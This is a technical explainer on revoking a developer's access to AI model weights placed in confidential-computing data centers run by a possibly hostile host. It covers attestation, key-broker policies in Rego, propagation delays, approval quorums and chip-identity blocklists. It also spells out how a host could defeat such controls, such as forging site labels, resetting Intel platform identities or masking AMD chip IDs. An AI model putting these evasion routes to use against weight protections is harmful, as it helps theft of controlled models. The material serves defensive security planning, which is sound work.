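# Revoking access to AI model weights on hardware someone else controls: the available levers and what each one reaches

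## How encrypted weights are unlocked at a remote site, and where copies of them end up

An AI model's weights are the numbers its developer sets in training, and anyone with a readable copy can run the model without the developer's consent. Developers still place weights in data centers that other companies own. They send the files encrypted, and a server there receives the decryption key only after its chips produce signed evidence of the hardware, firmware and software in use. If the host (the party that runs the facility and controls its power, network and physical access) turns hostile, or if someone seizes the building, the developer will want to revoke access to the weights. How far it can do so depends on which copies exist by then and who holds the keys to them.

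### Why a developer puts weights in someone else's building

A developer can sell access to a model and keep its weights by serving it over the internet from machines it chooses, but this does not suit every customer. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its design for on-site deployment mentions companies that want to keep sensitive data in an environment they control and prefer predictable costs to a metered bill. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives shorter network delays as another reason to deploy on site.

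Sometimes a developer needs server space in another company's facility. Under an NVIDIA scheme called Confidential Bare Metal, an AI lab operates and checks dedicated servers there, and NVIDIA places the infrastructure's owner outside the trusted boundary. Sina reported the launch on October 21, 2026, in *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*. American export policy also encourages running models at sites outside the developer's control. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the newsletter writer elsiejang1 describes a plan to put chips and data centers in partner countries, with US cloud firms as operators, and counts local employees and foreign states among the resulting threats to the weights.

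The current case is in the Gulf, where the Emirati company G42 is leading construction of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. By September the Emiratis were redesigning the campus, probably as scattered sites with some buildings underground, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported in December that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete. The redesign is meant to protect against missiles rather than theft, but a war can also put a building and its servers under someone else's control.

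### The parts of the lock

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read its memory. On the processors relevant here, the TEE contains a whole virtual machine, called the guest, and the memory controller encrypts the guest's memory with a key used only for that guest.

Isolation alone does little for a remote developer, who cannot see whether the guest is genuine. Attestation gives the developer a way to check. The chip signs a report on its identity, its firmware and the software it has loaded. The report records the software as measurements, which are cryptographic hashes that change if even one byte of the software changes.

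A service called the verifier compares the report with the values the developer expects and with collateral. Collateral is vendor-signed data (revocation lists, tables of firmware status) that shows whether a chip or firmware version is still acceptable. A second service, the key broker, releases a key if the verifier's result satisfies the key-release policy, which is the developer's set of rules on which software, firmware, chips and sites may receive one. In NVIDIA's design, the open-source software Trustee does both jobs. According to NVIDIA's documentation, it refuses any request without valid evidence by default.

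Developers usually encrypt the weights with a data key, then encrypt that key with a wrapping key. The wrapping key stays in a key management system, a service that performs operations with keys but never releases them. The encrypted data key can be stored on the same disk as the encrypted weights, since it is useless to anyone who cannot get it decrypted. The developer can therefore control access to terabytes of encrypted weights by protecting a wrapping key a few dozen bytes long.

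The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold, from the chip's circuits to the guest's operating system. It is large, and several companies build parts of it.

### Key release, step by step

NVIDIA published its reference architecture for this purpose, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Kubernetes*, in a version dated June 1, 2026. (Kubernetes is the software that assigns programs to servers.) NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, one of its chapters, breaks the process into twelve steps. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give more detail on the cryptographic exchange in the middle. Together they come to this:

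1. The developer encrypts the weights with the data key and sends the ciphertext to the site. The files can travel inside the software image, sit on storage at the site, or come from a download service after startup.
2. The developer builds and signs the program that will serve the model, and writes the key-release policy. The software supplier and the host register reference values, which are the measurements a correct machine should report.
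3. The host's scheduler picks a server and starts a guest on it. The hardware measures the guest's software as it loads.
4. The guest requests the key and receives a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The evidence must contain this nonce, so the host cannot record a good report today and replay it next month.
5. The guest collects evidence about the CPU, the GPUs, its own software and the policy it runs under. It adds a fresh public key, whose private half stays inside the TEE.
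6. The verifier checks the evidence. It rejects stale reports, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked collateral and GPUs in the wrong state.
7. If the result satisfies the policy, the key broker unwraps the data key and encrypts it to the guest's public key. The host's network carries the message, but only the guest can open it.
8. The guest decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the service begins to accept requests.

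The eighth step is difficult because the CPU and the GPUs are separate chips and the host can tap the connection between them. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, worked out how NVIDIA's H100 handles this by instrumenting the driver and observing its behavior. When the system starts, the driver inside the guest and a small processor on the GPU agree on a master secret and derive session keys from it. To move data, the guest encrypts it and puts it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, decrypts it and stores the result in a protected region that takes up most of the GPU's memory.

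The weights are plaintext in that region. A firewall blocks the host's access to them, but the H100 does not encrypt the memory inside the chip package, because the threat model treats opening the package and probing it as highly impractical. If the host detaches a GPU and tries to assign it to another virtual machine, a reset deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before anything outside can read it.

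Outsiders can check only part of such a system, so a developer using it still has to trust the vendor for much of it. Gu and colleagues found that the kernel driver was the only open-source component. They also scanned the GPU's 16-megabyte register space as an attacker on the host would. With protection on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what those fields do. They found leaks of metadata and timing, but no route to the weights themselves.

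The study dates from a time when the H100 could not use this mode across several GPUs, which large models need. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the reference architecture now list multi-GPU support for the H100, H200 and B200, provided that all the GPUs on a server are assigned to a single guest. An eight-GPU server therefore needs one key release. On the newer Vera Rubin racks, the protected domain spans 72 GPUs, so keys may be released per rack instead.

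NVIDIA's twelve steps end when the service starts taking traffic. By then the guest has its key, and it doesn't need the broker again until it next starts up. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* reflects this in its test for a key that the developer has disabled, where decryption fails "during boot or startup". The appendix also lists emergency disablement of key release among the events an operator should plan for.

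Some of the tooling is still at an early stage. In September 2026, OPAQUE proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, for tying weights to approved hardware. Its public demo uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

### Who controls what

The developer owns the weights, the serving program and the list of approved measurements. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* also makes the developer responsible for operating the verifier and the key-release service, or hiring someone to do so. The host runs the servers, their firmware and GPU settings, the storage and the network. The host also decides which guest starts on which machine and when.

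However strict a developer's policy is, it ultimately relies on checking a chip vendor's signature. NVIDIA signs the GPU's firmware and burns a unique identity key into each chip at manufacture, and the key that signs attestation reports derives from that identity. Intel or AMD does the corresponding job for the CPU.

The key-release authority, which may be the developer or a contractor, sets the verifier's reference values and configures the key broker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the decryption policy can in practice decrypt the weights, so a hostile host would have good reason to target the authority's staff and passwords before attacking the chips.

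The developer's control also depends on where the key management system runs. Of the three places the white paper considers, the cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient. But the provider has physical and network access to that service and could bypass the policy, so if the provider is also the host, the developer loses control when relations break down. Another option is a machine that belongs to the developer. This keeps the policy out of the host's reach, but it requires building a secure key service and connecting to it over an outside network. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover*, the start of its guide to Trustee, puts the verifier and broker on a separate cluster in a trusted environment for similar reasons.

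The last option is to run the key system inside the TEE at the remote site, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, as effectively requiring this for the top two of its five security levels, which are meant for models whose theft would be dangerous. This is sound advice for stopping thieves who break into a key server, but the developer can't withhold the key from a hostile host if it is already at the host's site. A developer that wants to be able to cut a site off therefore has a reason to keep the wrapping key elsewhere, even if that weakens its protection against other attackers. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic white paper does not discuss this conflict, but for particularly risky models it suggests keeping the key system offline except when a server needs to decrypt weights.

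### What the design leaves out

According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the design is meant to stop an administrator from reading the guest's memory, pulling plaintext weights off a disk or attaching a debugger. It does not cover physical attacks, side channels (in which an attacker infers secrets from things like timing), bugs in the inference code inside the guest, or a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service.

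These gaps may be tolerable for an ordinary cloud customer, because a commercial provider that physically probed its own servers would risk its business. A host that has seized a site has no such business to lose, and it can keep the hardware for years. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose definition the white paper adopts, sets the goal of making attacks during execution not "economically or logically viable". Whether an attack is viable depends on how much the attacker is willing to spend.

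The design also doesn't protect against denial of service. The host can delete the workload, block the network or refuse to start a guest, and NVIDIA says the operator remains trusted for availability. When the host is the adversary, the main problem is that the developer may want the machines to stop but doesn't control their power. Any command it sends reaches a server only if the host lets it through.

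Anthropic's early design relied even more heavily on the host. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, the announcement that accompanied the white paper, describes a small loader program that decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator. Not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing at the time, so Anthropic said it would rely on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. The company called this design a sketch. It would work well against outside hackers or a careless engineer, but an adversary who seized the data center would control the hypervisor.

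### The copies that exist after a week

Once a site has been running for a week, the weights exist there in several forms, and the host can do different things with each.

The stored ciphertext is the easiest copy to overlook. It sits on disks, in backups and in snapshots, and the host can duplicate it without breaking the encryption. The developer can't delete the duplicates or even count them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list "harvest now, decrypt later" among the risks, in which a thief keeps the ciphertext until the key system is compromised or someone breaks the cipher.

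A running copy is the set of decrypted weights inside a TEE that has received the key. If the protection holds, the host cannot read the weights, but it may still be able to use them by prompting the service like any other customer, unless the developer restricts who can send prompts. The copy lasts as long as the guest does. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* allows a guest to write weights to its own encrypted storage where the policy permits, and calls for temporary readable files to be cleaned up at shutdown.

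Keys are stored locally for reliability. In NVIDIA's design, a workload "fails closed" when the key broker is unreachable, so an outage at the developer's end can keep a rebooted server out of service. Two ways to avoid this are to cache the data key at the site or to seal it, which means encrypting it under a key that the chip will derive again only for the same software on the same machine. Either way, the server can restart without contacting the developer, even after it has been seized.

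An extracted copy is a set of decrypted weights that the host holds outside the TEE. The host could get one through a bug in the serving program, a physical attack, or a bribed administrator at the key-release authority. Encryption no longer protects such a copy, and the developer may never find out that it exists.

Finally, the developer's own machines hold checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) that the site is still due to receive. The developer may already have encrypted them with keys that the site can obtain.

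### An example site

Suppose a host runs 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each. 600 of the servers are serving a model, each with a full copy in a single guest, and the other 400 are idle. Three encrypted checkpoints are stored on the site's disks, each under its own data key, and the 600 servers run the newest one. The developer keeps the key broker and the wrapping key off-site. A second site, run by a friendly host, uses the same models, so any change the developer makes to the keys or the policy for both sites will also affect a customer who has done nothing wrong.

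At hour zero the host takes control. It shuts out the developer's staff, keeps the power on, and decides which network traffic passes, but it has not broken any TEE.

| Kind of copy | What exists at hour zero |
|---|---|
| Stored ciphertext | Three checkpoints on disk, plus any backups or duplicates the host has made |
| Running copies | 600, in the memory of 4,800 GPUs |
| Locally kept keys | None if every restart goes through the key broker; up to one per serving server if the developer allowed caching or sealing |
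| Extracted copies | None that the developer knows of |
| Undelivered checkpoints | All later versions, still with the developer |

The 400 idle servers hold no key, but they are genuine machines with approved firmware, and the seizure has not changed their software. Their attestation reports look the same at hour one as they did the day before. If one of them requests a key for any of the three checkpoints before the developer changes the policy, the key broker will release it.

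## Withdrawing permission to release keys

The developer can shut out the 400 idle servers by changing the key broker's rules for releasing keys. The broker and the wrapping key are off-site, so the host can't block the change, and the developer doesn't need a chip vendor's help. The change doesn't destroy the keys, so the developer can restore access if the alarm proves false.

### Where the developer can refuse a request

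*Policies*, in the documentation for Confidential Containers (the open-source project behind Trustee), describes two policies that the developer can edit. The attestation policy defines how the verifier compares a machine's evidence with the reference values. The resource policy then determines which secrets the broker releases to which workloads. A developer can deny a site or workload in the resource policy, or delete an approved measurement from the reference values so that any machine reporting it fails attestation.

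Two blunter options are to disable the wrapping key in the key management system, which stops anyone from unwrapping the data keys, and to shut down the broker, which stops it from responding to any requests.

How the developer set up the broker determines which of these methods work. According to Confidential Containers, Trustee can take a secret from its own storage, from a plugin or from an external key management system. If the broker already stores the data keys in usable form, it will keep releasing them after the developer disables the wrapping key. Deleting measurements doesn't cover GPUs in the setup that Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* describes, because Trustee forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service and the developer keeps no list of GPU reference values. To refuse a GPU firmware version there, the developer has to write a rule into the GPU attestation policy.

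### One policy, before and after

Developers write Trustee's policies in Rego, a language for access rules. The example below relies on init-data, configuration text that the host supplies when it starts a guest and that the hardware measures. Developers can define their own fields in init-data, and here the developer has added a site name, which is `site-1` for the example site and `site-2` for the friendly one.

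Before the seizure:

```
package policy
import rego.v1

default allow = false

cpu := input["submods"]["cpu0"]
claims := cpu["ear.veraison.annotated-evidence"]["init_data_claims"]

allow if {
    data.plugin == "resource"
    data["resource-path"][1] == "weights"
    cpu["ear.status"] == "affirming"
    claims["site"] in {"site-1", "site-2"}
}
```

After it, only the last condition changes:

```
    claims["site"] in {"site-2"}
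```

In both versions, the broker refuses every request that the rule in braces does not allow. The rule covers secrets stored under a path marked "weights" and requires a good attestation result for the CPU. A production rule would test the GPUs as well. To withdraw a single checkpoint, the developer would add a condition on the last part of the path, which names the key.

In an emergency, the developer can refuse every request with the command-line client's built-in `--deny-all` policy, without writing any Rego. To return to normal, the developer should restore a saved copy of the old policy, edited to leave out the seized site. The client's `--default` policy would be unsafe here because it allows any request whose evidence comes from a real TEE, with no guarantee about the firmware or software inside, so all 400 idle servers would pass.

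Amazon's cloud, AWS, can do the same job for programs in Nitro Enclaves, its isolated virtual machines, without a separate broker. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, by the security auditing company Trail of Bits, includes a key policy with a statement that lets one role decrypt with the key if the enclave's image has the expected hash. Deleting that statement would withdraw the enclave's permission, but it would leave in place another statement that gives the account's root identity full rights. Trail of Bits points out that this second statement opens the key to any role the account's own access rules authorize, without attestation.

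### The next request from an idle server

The *KBS Attestation Protocol*, a specification that Ding Ma, James Hunt and others developed for Trustee's key exchange, describes what happens if the host starts a guest on an idle server after the change. The guest still passes attestation, during which the broker gives it a session cookie and a signed record of the result, called a token. The guest then requests the checkpoint's key, presenting the cookie or the token. The broker runs the resource policy and refuses the request because `site-1` is no longer on the list.

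The confidential-devhub tutorial *Restrict resource access in Trustee* shows such a refusal. It starts three workloads in TEEs that pass attestation, but allows only one to get a dataset's decryption key. The other two get an error. In the broker's log from February 2026, a refusal took less than a millisecond and appeared as "PolicyDeny" with the web status code 401. The specification calls for code 403 when a guest has passed attestation but lacks permission, and for 401 when it has not authenticated. An alarm for attempts from the seized site should therefore look for the policy error rather than the status code.

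On the guest's side, NVIDIA's *Attestation* shows the message "Access denied by policy" in a client warning that also calls for a new handshake, so one locked server may leave many refusals in the log. The broker can also refuse the guest before it reaches the weights. The tutorial notes that the broker applies the resource policy to every secret, including the rules a guest needs to check its software's signature, so under `--deny-all` a guest set up to check signatures can't complete its startup checks.

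### How long the old permission lasts

Cloud key services keep copies of their settings on many machines, so a change takes time to reach them all. The sources for the delays in the table are AWS, Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency*, Yandex Cloud's *Key consistency* and Red Hat's guide to Trustee.

| Change | Documented time to take effect |
|---|---|
| Most changes in AWS's key service | Usually under a few seconds, in some cases several minutes (AWS) |
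| AWS tags or aliases that control access to a key | Up to five minutes (AWS) |
| Disabling a key version at Google | Up to one minute, exceptionally several hours (Google Cloud) |
| Removing a user's permission at Google | Seconds (Google Cloud) |
| Setting a key inactive at Yandex | Up to three hours (Yandex Cloud) |
| New reference values in Trustee | Possibly several minutes (Red Hat) |

If access has to stop at once, Google advises removing the permission to use the key, because a disabled key version can stay usable while the change spreads. In the example, the developer would first remove the broker's own permission to use the wrapping key and then disable the key.

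There is no published figure for how long a change to Trustee's resource policy takes to apply, and the timing depends on how the developer runs Trustee. In the tutorial, the administrator edits a configuration file and restarts the broker to load it. By default, Kubernetes keeps the old copy of a program running until the new one is ready, so the old copy can briefly continue answering requests under the old policy. If the developer runs several copies of the broker, each has to load the new policy, and it is worth sending each one a test request to check.

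A guest at the seized site may have passed attestation a minute before the policy or reference values changed and still hold a valid token. A new resource policy can block that guest, because Trustee runs the policy on every request, with the token as input. Deleting a reference value takes longer to work, because the verifier consults reference values only when it examines evidence. A token issued before the deletion still records a good result, and the guest can use it to obtain keys until it expires. A sample configuration in confidential-devhub's *Configure the Trustee operator* sets the token's life at five minutes, while the illustrative token in the protocol specification lasts eight hours. With the five-minute setting, a deleted measurement could still be used to obtain keys for the several minutes the deletion takes to propagate, plus five minutes until the last token expires.

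Trustee's session cookie has a time limit separate from the token's. In *Revisit auth session timeout*, a public discussion among the software's contributors, mythi (2024) proposed merging the two limits because they can conflict. Another contributor replied that an expired token forces a new attestation, and so does an expired session if the guest sends no token. A third observed that, at the time, one of the token checkers did not appear to test validity. A developer relying on expiry should test whether its own broker rejects an expired token.

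Some installations use two brokers, which Confidential Containers calls passport mode. One broker has the evidence verified, and the other accepts the resulting token and releases secrets. If only the verifying broker were shut down, anyone with an unexpired token could still get secrets from the releasing broker, so the deny rule belongs on the releasing broker. On AWS, permission to use a key can also persist through grants, which are attached to the key separately from its policy. Grants have no expiry date, and deleting a statement from the policy does not cancel them.

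All these delays are probably shorter than the time the developer takes to notice that something is wrong. A host that plans a seizure can start guests on all 400 idle servers the day before, while its permission is still valid, and have 1,000 copies running at hour zero instead of 600. The developer could limit this by capping the number of keys a site may receive. Trustee's resource policy receives the requested path and the token but keeps no count of earlier releases, so the cap would need a separate counter.

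OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, the standard that Pogorelec reported on, stores the release conditions beside the model. Imran Siddique, in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026), says the release decision comes before an agent's first request to the model and must also survive later software updates. But the host controls any file stored next to the encrypted weights and can keep an old version. Withdrawal therefore works only if the broker checks a current copy that the developer controls.

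### What else each change cuts off

The example site shares its models with a friendly one, so the developer has to consider how far each change reaches.

| Change | Requests it stops | Effect on the friendly site | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny one workload in the resource policy | Those from guests with that workload's label | None if the label is unique | Restore the saved policy |
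| Deny one checkpoint's path | Those for that checkpoint's key | None if the rule also names the site | Restore the saved policy |
| Deny one site | Those from guests with that site's label | None | Restore the saved policy |
| Delete a reference value | Those from any machine reporting that measurement | The same software fails there too | Enter the value again and wait for it to spread |
| Disable the wrapping key | Those for every data key wrapped under it | Fails unless it has its own wrapping key | Enable the key again |
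| Shut down the broker | All | Fails unless it has its own broker | Start the broker again |

Every change in the table can be reversed. At Google, re-enabling a key version takes effect instantly, so the developer loses little time by disabling the key first and investigating afterwards.

If a developer gives each site its own wrapping key in advance, disabling the key for `site-1` does not affect `site-2`. The encrypted weights can still be identical at both sites, since only the small encrypted data key differs. Rotating the wrapping key to a new version, which cloud services make easy, is no substitute for disabling it. Trail of Bits warns that data keys protected by a compromised wrapping key remain decryptable after rotation.

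### Who should be able to make the change

It should be easy to withdraw permission and hard to restore it, because wrongly restoring it does much more harm than wrongly withdrawing it. If the developer withdraws permission by mistake, servers that are already running carry on, and customers notice only when a server restarts. If somebody restores permission by mistake or under threat, the host can start copies of the model on all its idle servers, and the developer can't recall those copies.

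Quorums can make permission easy to withdraw and hard to restore. If any *k* of *n* people can approve an action, an adversary must control *k* of them to force it and *n* − *k* + 1 of them to block it. Suppose the developer names five people and lets any one of them withdraw permission. The host would have to silence all five to prevent a withdrawal. If restoring permission takes four, the host would have to coerce four. It could block the restoration by controlling two, but that would only keep its own servers locked and inconvenience the friendly site. The five should not all live or travel where the host, or the state behind it, can detain them.

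Trustee does not by itself separate the power to deny key release from the power to allow it. According to Confidential Containers' *KBS Client Tool*, every configuration change requires the administrator's private key, and the same key can install `--deny-all` or `--allow-all`. The developer could put the key inside a service that submits a denial when one authorized person requests it, but submits any other policy only after four approvals. Under Red Hat's setup, a cluster administrator could bypass this service by editing the policy file directly, so direct access to the cluster must also require four approvals.

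On AWS, Trail of Bits recommends requiring multi-factor authentication for critical operations on a key and not letting whoever manages the key also decrypt with it. It also describes a way to forbid all future changes to a key's policy, which would stop an insider from loosening it. This restriction would also stop the developer from tightening the policy after a seizure, so the developer would have to disable the key instead. The key's owner can still ask AWS support to restore the default policy. Trail of Bits does not know how AWS authenticates such requests, and a host that has captured an employee with the right credentials might try to make one.

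According to the table of changes in NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, the operator's audit record of an emergency disablement should state who disabled key release, why, what was affected and how recovery is approved. In the example, the entry would name the person who acted, give the seizure as the reason, list `site-1` and its three checkpoints, and identify the four people whose consent is needed to reopen the site. Recording the recovery rule on the day key release is disabled helps against coercion, because a later request to reopen the site can be checked against it.

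Besides NVIDIA's four items, a developer facing a hostile host should record when the withdrawal took effect on each broker, and which keys that broker released to the site between the last moment the developer trusted the host and the withdrawal. The developer can use those releases to work out whether the host has 600 running copies or 1,000. AWS's logs help with this because, according to its documentation, they include the enclave's image measurement from the attestation evidence with each request. For other changes to the broker or key service, NVIDIA calls for attestation tests that should succeed and tests that should fail. The same practice suits a withdrawal, after which a request with the seized site's label should fail and one from the friendly site should still work.

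### Why the 600 serving machines carry on

Refusing key requests affects only the machines that make them. The 400 idle servers stay locked for as long as the broker refuses. The 600 serving machines already have their key and don't need to request it, and the developer has no way to remove it from their memory.

Unless the site keeps a key locally, a restart would cut off access to the weights, because the new guest would need the key and the broker would refuse to release it. But the host decides when to restart, and the developer can't force it to. An unwilling host that understands the design will postpone software updates, maintain the cooling and avoid restarting the 600 guests, so the copies will keep running until something else stops them.

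Before any seizure, the developer can build the serving program to renew its permission at intervals. If the program erased its keys and stopped unless it got a fresh approval from the broker every 24 hours, withdrawing permission would end all 600 running copies within a day, even if the host cut the network. NVIDIA's key-release sequence includes no such renewal. With renewal, a long outage at the developer's end would stop healthy servers at every site, and the program would need a clock that the host cannot slow down. Like everything else here, renewal would also depend on the TEE remaining secure.

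### Evidence that fits the wrong site

Even for the idle servers, withdrawal is enough only if the broker can verify which site a request comes from. The policy shown earlier doesn't allow this, because its `site` field is part of the init-data, which the host supplies when it starts a guest. The hardware measures the init-data but doesn't check whether the site is correct. After the developer removes `site-1` from the list, the host can start a guest with the field set to `site-2`. The broker then releases the key because the chip is genuine, the software is approved and the signature is valid.

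A stricter policy would compare a hash of the whole init-data block, as the confidential-devhub tutorial does. The host would then have to reproduce the friendly site's text exactly. In the tutorial, this text is the broker's address and certificate, some settings, and the rules for the guest's software agent. None of it is secret, and it is in the file that an operator uses to deploy the workload. The host already has its own version of that file, which may differ from the friendly site's by a single word.

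Practical CoCo's *Key Release*, an unsigned guide to these systems, distinguishes two properties that a release policy should check. Session binding ties the evidence to the guest making the request. Instance identity tells apart separate launches of the same program.

Trustee provides session binding by including a hash of the guest's public key in the signed evidence. This defeats a relay, in which the seized site forwards evidence from an approved machine elsewhere, because only the approved machine can decrypt the reply. Google Cloud describes how, without session binding, an attacker can intercept the exchange and impersonate the workload. Session binding does not protect against a false site label, because the guest at the seized site did produce the evidence. Instance identity would help if the host could not choose it, but the host fills in the guide's example, a launch field called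 HOSTDATA.

The developer could instead require something that only the friendly site has. On AWS, an enclave needs ordinary account credentials as well as valid attestation, and a key policy can restrict requests to a particular private network. If each site has its own credentials, the developer can cancel the seized site's and leave the friendly site's working. This works only as long as the friendly site's staff and computers keep those credentials secure, because anyone who steals or buys them could use them from the seized building. A host that had extracted a chip's signing key could also forge the attestation evidence.

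Because a site label is easy to copy, the developer should deny keys to every site first and restore the friendly site's access afterwards. The friendly site's running servers keep working in the meantime, so the denial affects only restarts and new machines there. Before restoring access, the developer needs a list of the chips installed at the friendly site, because the host at the seized site can edit a site label but not the identity key built into a GPU.

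## Blocking individual chips by their identity

If the developer knows which chips are at the seized site, it can refuse them by identifier in the key-release policy. This works even if a hostile host types a false site label such as `site-2` into a startup file, because the host can't change the identity key that NVIDIA burned into each GPU. As with a site-level denial, the developer can do this alone and reverse it later. However, it needs an accurate list of chips, and some identifiers are easier to change than others.

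### What identifies a chip

NVIDIA signs a device certificate for each GPU's identity key. The key that signs attestation reports changes with the firmware because the GPU mixes firmware measurements into it, as Gu and colleagues describe. The device certificate stays the same, so it is the identifier to record for blocking a chip.

NVIDIA's verifier also reports an identifier called `ueid` for each GPU. In a sample result that Intel (2026) published for its Trust Authority attestation service, every GPU has a different 48-digit `ueid`. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the list of fields in these results, doesn't explain how NVIDIA computes the number. It also lists no option to hide the number or replace it with one identity for the whole provider.

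Intel issues a certificate for each server platform at each firmware level. These certificates can contain two 16-byte identifiers that don't depend on the firmware (Intel, 2020). The Platform Provisioning ID (PPID) appears in every certificate, and the Platform Instance ID appears only in certificates for servers with more than one CPU socket. Intel's sample result includes the Platform Instance ID but not the PPID, so a developer would have to read the PPID from the certificate.

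The owner of a multi-socket Intel server can replace both identifiers with a factory reset. The server's CPUs generate shared platform keys at random when they first start up together, and the PPID derives from those keys. According to Intel's guide to attestation on these servers, a factory reset in the BIOS (the server's startup firmware) deletes the stored keys. The same CPUs then generate new ones and become a new platform instance. Intel provides the reset for recycling servers, but a hostile host could use it to replace a blocklisted identity.

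After a reset, a server can't attest until it has registered with Intel, whose service rejects unknown or revoked CPUs. Registration relies on another identifier, unique to each CPU, but the platform certificate omits it and the developer's verifier never receives it. An owner can also replace one CPU and keep the old platform identity if Intel approves the new chip. On a single-socket server, however, the keys come from the CPU's fuses, so the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID) should be permanent.

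AMD's chip ID is permanent, but the host can keep it from the verifier. An AMD CPU normally signs reports with its Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which is derived from the chip's own secrets and its firmware versions. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE, explains that the chip ID appears in both the report and the VCEK's certificate. Some cloud providers don't want customers to identify individual chips, so AMD offers them a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD derives this key from a seed dedicated to the provider, and the VLEK's certificate contains no chip ID.

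AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) lets the host force a guest to use the VLEK. Another host setting, MaskChipId, zeros the chip ID field in the attestation report. With both in use, the evidence shows at most which provider the server belongs to. A third setting, MaskChipKey, leaves the report unsigned, but this doesn't help a hostile host because any working verifier rejects an unsigned report. A developer that wants to block individual AMD chips should accept only VCEK signatures and take the chip ID from the certificate. It has to agree on this with friendly hosts in advance, since some may use the VLEK.

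| Identifier | Stable? | Signed? | Can the host hide or replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA `ueid` and device certificate | Yes for the certificate, whose key is in the fuses | Yes, by NVIDIA | No documented way |
| Intel PPID and Platform Instance ID | Across firmware updates, yes; across a factory reset of a multi-socket server, no | Yes, in Intel's certificate | It can replace both by resetting and registering again |
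| AMD chip ID | Yes | Yes, in the report and the VCEK certificate | It can hide the ID with a VLEK and MaskChipId |

### Two kinds of list

A blocklist names the chips that may not receive a key. The policy below refuses a request if the CPU or any GPU is on the list. It adapts Intel's sample Rego policies, which loop over every GPU in a request. It uses short names in place of the real identifiers, and a production policy would also check the firmware and software.

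```
import rego.v1

default match := false

blocked_cpus := {"cpu-1"}
blocked_gpus := {"gpu-1", "gpu-2"}

match if {
    input.nvgpu["x-nvidia-overall-att-result"] == true
    not input.tdx.platform_instance_id in blocked_cpus
    every gpu in input.nvgpu.claim_details {
        not gpu.ueid in blocked_gpus
    }
}
```

An allowlist names the chips that may receive a key. This version records which GPUs belong with which CPU, and requires the whole set to match:

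```
enrolled := {
    "cpu-2001": {"gpu-9001", "gpu-9002", "gpu-9003", "gpu-9004",
                 "gpu-9005", "gpu-9006", "gpu-9007", "gpu-9008"},
}

match if {
    input.nvgpu["x-nvidia-overall-att-result"] == true
    expected := enrolled[input.tdx.platform_instance_id]
    reported := {gpu.ueid | some gpu in input.nvgpu.claim_details}
    reported == expected
}
```

A developer running Trustee could write the same tests using Trustee's field names. The tests belong in the resource policy because a guest with an unexpired token could bypass a list in the attestation policy.

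The blocklist and the allowlist behave differently when an identifier is missing. In Rego, `not` succeeds if the value it tests doesn't exist, so the blocklist passes a GPU that has no `ueid`. An ordinary software update could remove an identifier. Version 1.0 of NVIDIA's claims includes a separate field for the GPU's UUID, another identifier, and versions 2.0 and 3.0 drop it. After such an update, a blocklist written for the UUID would stop blocking anything and produce no error, whereas an allowlist would refuse every server, which somebody would notice.

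### The inventory

A blocklist needs the identifiers of the chips at the seized site, and a host planning a seizure has reason to keep some of them out of the record. An allowlist avoids this problem because it needs only the identifiers of the chips at the friendly site, whose operator has good reason to cooperate.

The developer should build the inventory by having each server attest on delivery and recording the identifiers from the signed evidence. Serial numbers on an invoice are no substitute, because they come from the host or its supplier and don't appear in the evidence. If the key broker's logs record chip identifiers, they can fill some gaps, but only for servers that have requested a key, which the 400 idle servers in the example may never have done. NVIDIA might be able to help, because its attestation service collects the unique identities of the GPUs it checks. But it deletes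 this data when it no longer needs it, so a developer shouldn't rely on it.

Chips fail and owners replace them, so an inventory starts going out of date immediately.

| Event | Blocklist of seized chips | Allowlist of friendly chips |
|---|---|---|
| A chip the developer has never seen requests a key | Passes | Refused |
| The seized site installs new GPUs and no listed ones remain in the server | Passes if the CPU is also unlisted | Refused |
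| The friendly site replaces a failed GPU | Passes | Refused until the developer enrolls the new GPU |
| The host resets a seized Intel server | The new CPU identity passes, but the GPUs are still refused | Refused |
| Someone steals a server from the friendly site | Passes | Passes until the developer removes it from the list |

An allowlist reduces availability at the friendly site. All eight GPUs in a server go to one guest, so a single unenrolled replacement keeps the whole server from getting its key until it is enrolled. The site can reduce this delay by enrolling spare GPUs in advance. The developer could also relax the rule to require only that the CPU and GPUs belong to the same site, not the same server. Technicians could then move GPUs between machines without asking, but the check on which chips belong together would be weaker.

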